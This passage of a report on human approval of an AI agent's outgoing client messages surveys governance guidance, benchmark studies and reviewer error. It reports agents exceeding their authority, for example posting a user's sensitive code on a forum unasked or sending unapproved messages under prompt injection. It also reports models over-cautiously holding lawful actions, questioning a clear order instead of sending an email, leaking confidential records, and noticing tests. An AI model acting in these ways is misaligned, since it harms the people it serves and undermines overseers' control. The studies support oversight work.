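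Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first of its kind in the world. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework offers recommendations and does not require companies to approve every message. It counts sent messages as irreversible, but it also says that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. A narrow pre-approval fits that position well.

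Technology companies' advice is in some ways stricter. OpenAI's computer-use guide says the agent should ask immediately before sending or posting anything on the user's behalf. Earlier permission can be enough for some listed actions, such as uploading files, but sending a message isn't among them. AWS classes external communications as higher-risk actions, which it suggests should either have no standing permission or need confirmation again at set intervals. Brackwater's expiry date meets the second condition.

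Under OpenAI's rule, someone would have to confirm every delivery date, spending $4 to save $1.60. The rule makes more sense for the agents in the guide, which operate a screen and could write anything to anyone. By contrast, Brackwater's gate compares each reply with a fixed template, so the head of support knows in advance almost exactly what will go out.

In practice, companies are often less strict. IMDA recommends limiting authority to a fixed time or a session, yet its own case study of CodeBuddy describes approvals for computer commands that are permanent for a project or command. In its March review, Model Context Protocol reported that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to isolate the agent from other systems. Isolation works well for programming, but an agent that answers clients can't be fully isolated because it has to send them messages.

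At Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, employees vet outsiders' messages before the company's public-facing agent sees them, according to an IMDA case study. They filter out attacks and attempts to extract secrets. The case study mentions no approval of the agent's replies. Vetting incoming messages should stop many prompt injections, but the agent can still invent an answer to an innocent question, as Cursor's customers found. Stability Solutions expects to drop the check as the agent improves.

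Dayos, whose agent resolves most internal IT requests alone, has a reviewer examine a sample of the automated actions every two weeks. It chose this method for actions that it can reverse. Brackwater could review its delivery-date replies the same way, but a client may have acted on a wrong date long before the reviewer finds it. Brackwater should therefore check its first few hundred replies daily, and move to a sample every two weeks only if they contain very few mistakes.

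## How well do agents judge when to ask, and how well do people review?

In recent tests, AI models almost always followed clear written rules about when to ask, but they often overstepped when they had to judge for themselves. People who review agents' work also make mistakes, and a company can't tell how many from the share of drafts they approve. Before the company decides to review less, it needs to test its reviewers and keep a record of errors.

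### Choosing to comply, refuse or escalate

An agent can fail to escalate when it should, or escalate when it doesn't need to. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests this judgement with 2,400 cases based on public reports from fields such as aviation, policing and emergency management. In each case a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. Each of the three responses is correct in about a third of the cases.

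Eight models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to small open models, chose correctly 59% of the time on average when they decided alone. They escalated in 3.8% of the cases where they should have complied or refused. A low rate does not by itself show good judgment, since a model that never escalates would score zero. The two smallest models never escalated needlessly, but they were right only 41% and 44% of the time. Needless escalation made up less than 3 of the 41 percentage points of error. In the other errors, models failed to escalate or confused complying with refusing.

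Sheshanarayana and Magar then split the decision among three specialist agents that checked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight. A final agent read their advice and decided. Accuracy fell to 55%, and needless escalation rose to 28%. When one specialist considered all three questions together, needless escalation was 16%. Some final agents gave great weight to a single vote for caution. One Mistral model followed a lone recommendation to escalate in 70% of cases, but followed a lone recommendation to comply in only 0.2%.

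Brackwater could build such a panel, with one agent checking contract terms, another confidentiality and a third tone. If one agent's objection is enough to trigger a request for approval, the company should expect many unnecessary requests. In the test, a simple majority vote led to less unnecessary escalation for most models. However, the models are old, and each ran only once in each set-up. All three specialists were also looking for reasons not to comply, so a differently designed panel might do better.

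### Judging an action and taking one

Newer models can be too cautious when they judge a proposed action. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) showed models 106 workplace actions with the available evidence and asked whether each should proceed. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the acceptable actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

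In one unsafe case, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal check has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the matching acceptable case, the agent is about to send one notice for A$2,840, and signed checks confirm its legal basis and the recipient's eligibility. Even so, 24 of the 30 combinations held it. The models seem to have reacted to the case's resemblance to a known scandal and given too little weight to the evidence that this notice was lawful.

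Agents that carry out a task themselves show almost the opposite problem, sometimes doing more than the user allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. Without permission to post, the agent replies there from the user's account, includes sensitive code in the reply, and then reports the correct fix to the user.

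The four models in this study, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. In matched tasks, they exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%), so Brackwater can't solve the problem just by filtering out hostile emails.

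In one study, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have prevented some errors, but the study doesn't prove this, because agents may also be more likely to ask when the limits of their task are obvious. The simulated user always answered and never approved a forbidden action, whereas a busy account manager might miss a question or approve something forbidden.

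*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) directly compared how models judge actions with how they act. Ten models first judged proposed actions, choosing whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were then given 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out tasks than when judging actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question.

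The two set-ups differ in several ways, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. A model that is judging sees the exact action and a list of answers that includes asking, while a model that is working has to come up with the action itself and notice that it might need permission. This difference may also help explain why the models in the debt-notice test were so cautious and those with real tasks were not.

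For Brackwater, this is another reason to test the agent with its actual email tool. Asking it in a chat window whether it would send an email could give far too favourable a result. A second model that checks finished drafts may be more cautious than the agent that wrote them, but it could also hold too many. If it wrongly held 28% of 200 delivery-date replies a day, employees would have 56 extra drafts to check, at a cost of about $225. The share would probably be lower for such simple messages.

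In the same study, Pochampally tested 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether other people would see the result. This barely affected how often most models acted. The changes ranged from a fall of 16.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, whereas making an action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 16.7 to 63.3 points. The pairs came from only three types of situation, but the result gives companies a reason not to assume that a model will be more careful because a client will read its message.

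### Keeping information confidential

An agent may also need to recognise that it should not answer a question. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CRMArena-Pro*, using simulated customer databases built on Salesforce, a widely used sales system. They asked agents for other customers' contact details, internal sales analyses and unpublished pricing rules, all of which the agents were supposed to refuse to share.

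With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 0% to 34% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.4% to 24%. But the share of legitimate customer-facing tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 39% to 33%. For most models, the instruction worked less well in longer conversations.

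The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not be typical of current models. The safest remedy is to restrict the agent's access to records, because this doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If Brackwater's agent can open only the records of the client it is writing to, it can't reveal another client's discount.

### What makes a model act or check back

The wording of an agent's instructions can change its behaviour considerably. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 artificial situations, varying 12 features of those situations. It measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that broke a norm or went against what people intended. Instructions to act independently or to consult people had some of the largest effects. Telling a model that people would review its actions had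 a weaker and less consistent effect.

So an employee who adds "use your initiative" to Brackwater's instructions may change more than she intends. Brackwater should treat such phrases as changes to the agent's authority and test their effect before using them.

In one of the study's situations, an employee tells an email assistant to send a message opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. In versions where the request conflicted with the assistant's own goals, recent Claude models often asked the employee to clarify instead of sending the email. Järviniemi and colleagues count this as unsanctioned, because the employee had given a clear order and time was short, but they accept that the models may have had a harmless reason to ask.

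Whether that question was a mistake depends on what the company wants. If an account manager tells Brackwater's agent to send a routine reminder today, the agent over-escalates by stopping to discuss it. If the email accuses a partner of fraud, Brackwater would probably want the agent to ask. A test of when agents ask therefore needs an agreed answer, for each case, on whether the agent should ask. A company using a published score should check whether it agrees with those answers.

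The researchers designed these situations to provoke unsanctioned behaviour, and some models wrote that they were probably in a test. The results are therefore better evidence of what influences a model than of how often an office assistant will disobey.

Stating that external communication needs sign-off greatly reduces unapproved outside messages. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), this rule stopped such messages from two of three models and reduced them from 65% to 12% of cases for the third.

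Pochampally likewise found that three models given explicit written rules decided correctly 97% to 100% of the time when the rule settled the answer. All six errors were unnecessary questions. A rule such as "Ask before sending any message that mentions a price" should therefore work much better than "ask when appropriate". Brackwater still needs an approval gate because of the 12%, where one model sent messages that a clear rule prohibited.

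### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed some of its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better.

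Either mistake could happen at Brackwater. The head of sales might accept a wrong price without opening the price list. Or the draft might leave out a cancellation fee, and she might not think of it because the summary on her screen doesn't mention it. If she wrote the reply herself, she would have to look up the terms.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving too many requests. Experienced users in Anthropic's study of its programming agent, described earlier, readily stopped approving actions one by one, but the study didn't measure how often people accept drafts they have read. According to Serdar and Mertayak, Anthropic has since added automatic checks to the agent, partly to reduce approval fatigue.

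Reviewers can also get worse at catching mistakes as an agent makes fewer of them. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed a much larger share of targets when they were rare. Reading emails is a different task, but the same could happen there. An approver who hasn't found a mistake in months has less reason to keep looking and may miss the next one.

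Some disagreements are about the scope of an instruction rather than attention. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent proposed more than the user had asked for, such as moving a meeting when asked to look for calendar conflicts. At least two of the three human judges would have let the agent act in eight of the 12 cases, while all ten models became much less willing to act. The judges were computer science students, and account managers might be stricter. Still, a company can't assume that its employees agree on what an instruction permits.

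The wording of the question also affects how well people review. Two reviewers in the same study agreed on 97% of sampled actions when asked whether the agent had done what was intended, but agreed only weakly on whether the action was correct. An approver at Brackwater will probably judge an email better when asked "Does this price match the client's contract?" than when asked "Is this email OK?"

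### Acceptance rates and planted errors

Suppose the head of sales reviews 100 contract replies drafted by an agent, corrects two and approves the rest unchanged. Her 98% approval rate could mean that the agent writes good drafts or that she isn't reading them carefully. If she catches 80% of harmful errors, her two corrections suggest that two or three drafts had errors and perhaps one got through. If she catches only 20%, about ten drafts had errors and eight of them went to clients.

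To find out which is more likely, Brackwater can have the gate occasionally show her a draft with a planted error and record whether she catches it. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *r*, the share of errors that review catches, is 80%. With only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

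The planted mistakes should resemble serious real ones, such as a price from an expired contract or a client's file addressed to a rival, rather than misspelled names, which would only test proofreading. The gate must block every planted draft even if the approver passes it. Brackwater should also tell approvers in advance that some drafts will be tests, which makes them less likely to feel tricked and may keep them alert.

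This method will overestimate *r* if the planted errors are based on written records, because some real errors conflict with promises that nobody wrote down. Frequent tests may also make the head of sales more attentive, so Brackwater shouldn't assume that she will keep catching 80% if it stops the tests.

Review can be worthwhile even if the result is low. At the error rate and loss assumed earlier, a reviewer who catches only one harmful error in ten saves an average of $100 per contract reply, and each check costs $40. Brackwater should still try to improve its reviewer's work, for example by sending her fewer trivial drafts or having her open the price list before she can approve a price.

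### What a company should measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong in an approval flow. They work best when calculated separately for each kind of message, because in a combined figure thousands of harmless messages about delivery dates would hide a few bad contract replies.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Share of messages needing approval that the agent didn't flag | Nobody sees these unless someone checks messages the agent didn't flag |
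| Over-escalation | Share of messages not needing approval that the agent flagged | An agent that never asks scores zero |
| Edits before sending | Share of drafts in which the approver changed a fact, price, promise or recipient | Few edits may mean careless review |
| Time to decision | Time from the request to the answer, with reading time recorded separately | A long wait may mean that nobody had opened the draft |
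| Errors found afterwards | Harmful errors per 1,000 sent messages, from complaints and a random sample | Many clients never complain |

An agent's error rates can seem tolerable even when most of its approval requests are unnecessary. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 messages, of which 50 need approval. It flags 47 of the 50, so it misses 6%, about the same as the GPT-5.4 score reported earlier. It also flags 95 of the other 950, or 10%. The approver then receives 142 requests, two thirds of them unnecessary.

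If neither the agent nor the gate flags a promise, the gate's records won't show that it should have been escalated. A rule against prices, for instance, might miss "we'll match whatever they're offering". To find these cases, somebody has to read a random sample of the messages that went out without approval.

Time to decision helps identify approvals that were too fast. A 300-word contract reply takes about a minute to read, so an approver who accepts one in four seconds almost certainly hasn't read it. But a slow approval doesn't prove that she read the draft carefully, because she may have left it open during a phone call. Brackwater should look more closely at fast approvals, and plant errors in drafts to measure what she catches.

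It should also record which questions a simple yes can't answer. When agents in Pochampally's study asked for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led them to act 97.5% of the time. When they asked about timing, the same reply worked only a third of the time. A question like "Should I send this today or wait until Thursday?" needs an answer that names a day, so an approval screen with only yes and no buttons will waste people's time.

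### When a good record justifies less review

Suppose reviewers have checked *n* drafts of one kind and found no harmful errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a run of good drafts may be luck. If the rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* clean drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

If an agent writes 100 drafts with no harmful errors, the *95% upper bound* on its harmful error rate is 3%. An agent with a higher error rate would produce 100 such drafts in a row less than 5% of the time.

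Under the earlier cost rule, review costs more than it saves when *p* is below *c* / (*r* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of a check and *L* the loss from a harmful error. Brackwater therefore needs about 3 × *r* × *L* / *c* clean drafts before it can drop the review with reasonable confidence. The table uses the same invented costs as before, with *r* at 0.8. The assumed volumes are 200 delivery-date replies and three contract replies per working day, one newsletter a week and 40 press statements a year.

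| Message | Break-even error rate | Clean drafts needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-date reply | 2.5% | 120 | Less than a day |
| Contract reply | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 years |
| Newsletter | 0.125% | 2,400 | 46 years |
| Press statement | 0.0375% | 8,000 | 200 years |

One harmful error raises the requirement by more than half, to about 190 delivery-date replies or 4,700 contract replies. Brackwater should find out what caused the error before it continues counting.

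#### What the calculation assumes

The errors must be independent. If the delivery system is working on Tuesday, 120 correct replies that day may amount to only one successful test, because every reply could be wrong when the system fails on Friday. Brackwater could collect the 120 replies in a day, but it should spread them over several weeks, including a public holiday and a busy period.

The agent and its work must also stay the same during the count. A new model, instruction or connected tool can change the error rate, so the count should then start again. It should also restart if Brackwater begins selling to hospitals and the agent receives different questions. Four years is a long time to keep a model unchanged, so the target for contract replies is unrealistic too.

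Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they notice only 80%, a clean record is weaker evidence, so Brackwater needs 150 delivery-date replies, 3,750 contract replies, 3,000 newsletters or 10,000 press statements.

These larger numbers don't change if *r* is lower. A clean record is less convincing when the reviewer is careless, but her review is also worth less, and the two effects cancel out. If she notices only 10% of errors and finds none in 3,750 contract replies, the true error rate could still be 0.8%, at an average cost of $400 a message. Her review might not be worth $40, but the agent wouldn't be safe to leave alone, so Brackwater should find a better reviewer.

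#### Costly messages that are rare

Brackwater can't justify letting the agent send newsletters and press statements without approval on the basis of its record alone, because the company will never send enough of them. Reducing the possible loss can help more than waiting for a longer record. With the early batch of 600 newsletters described above, Brackwater would need only 24 clean issues if it always noticed a mistake within the hour. But if it noticed only half the mistakes in time, the average loss would still be about $15,000, and it would need about 1,200 clean issues, which would take 23 years.

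Brackwater could also test the agent on thousands of made-up press enquiries. This would probably reveal some weaknesses, but real journalists ask about things that nobody thought to include in a test. The agent may also behave differently in the test, as models did when Pochampally changed only how the question was presented. Someone would also have to check the answers. At $150 each, reviewing 8,000 of them would cost $1.2 million, enough to pay the spokesperson to review the real statements for 200 years.
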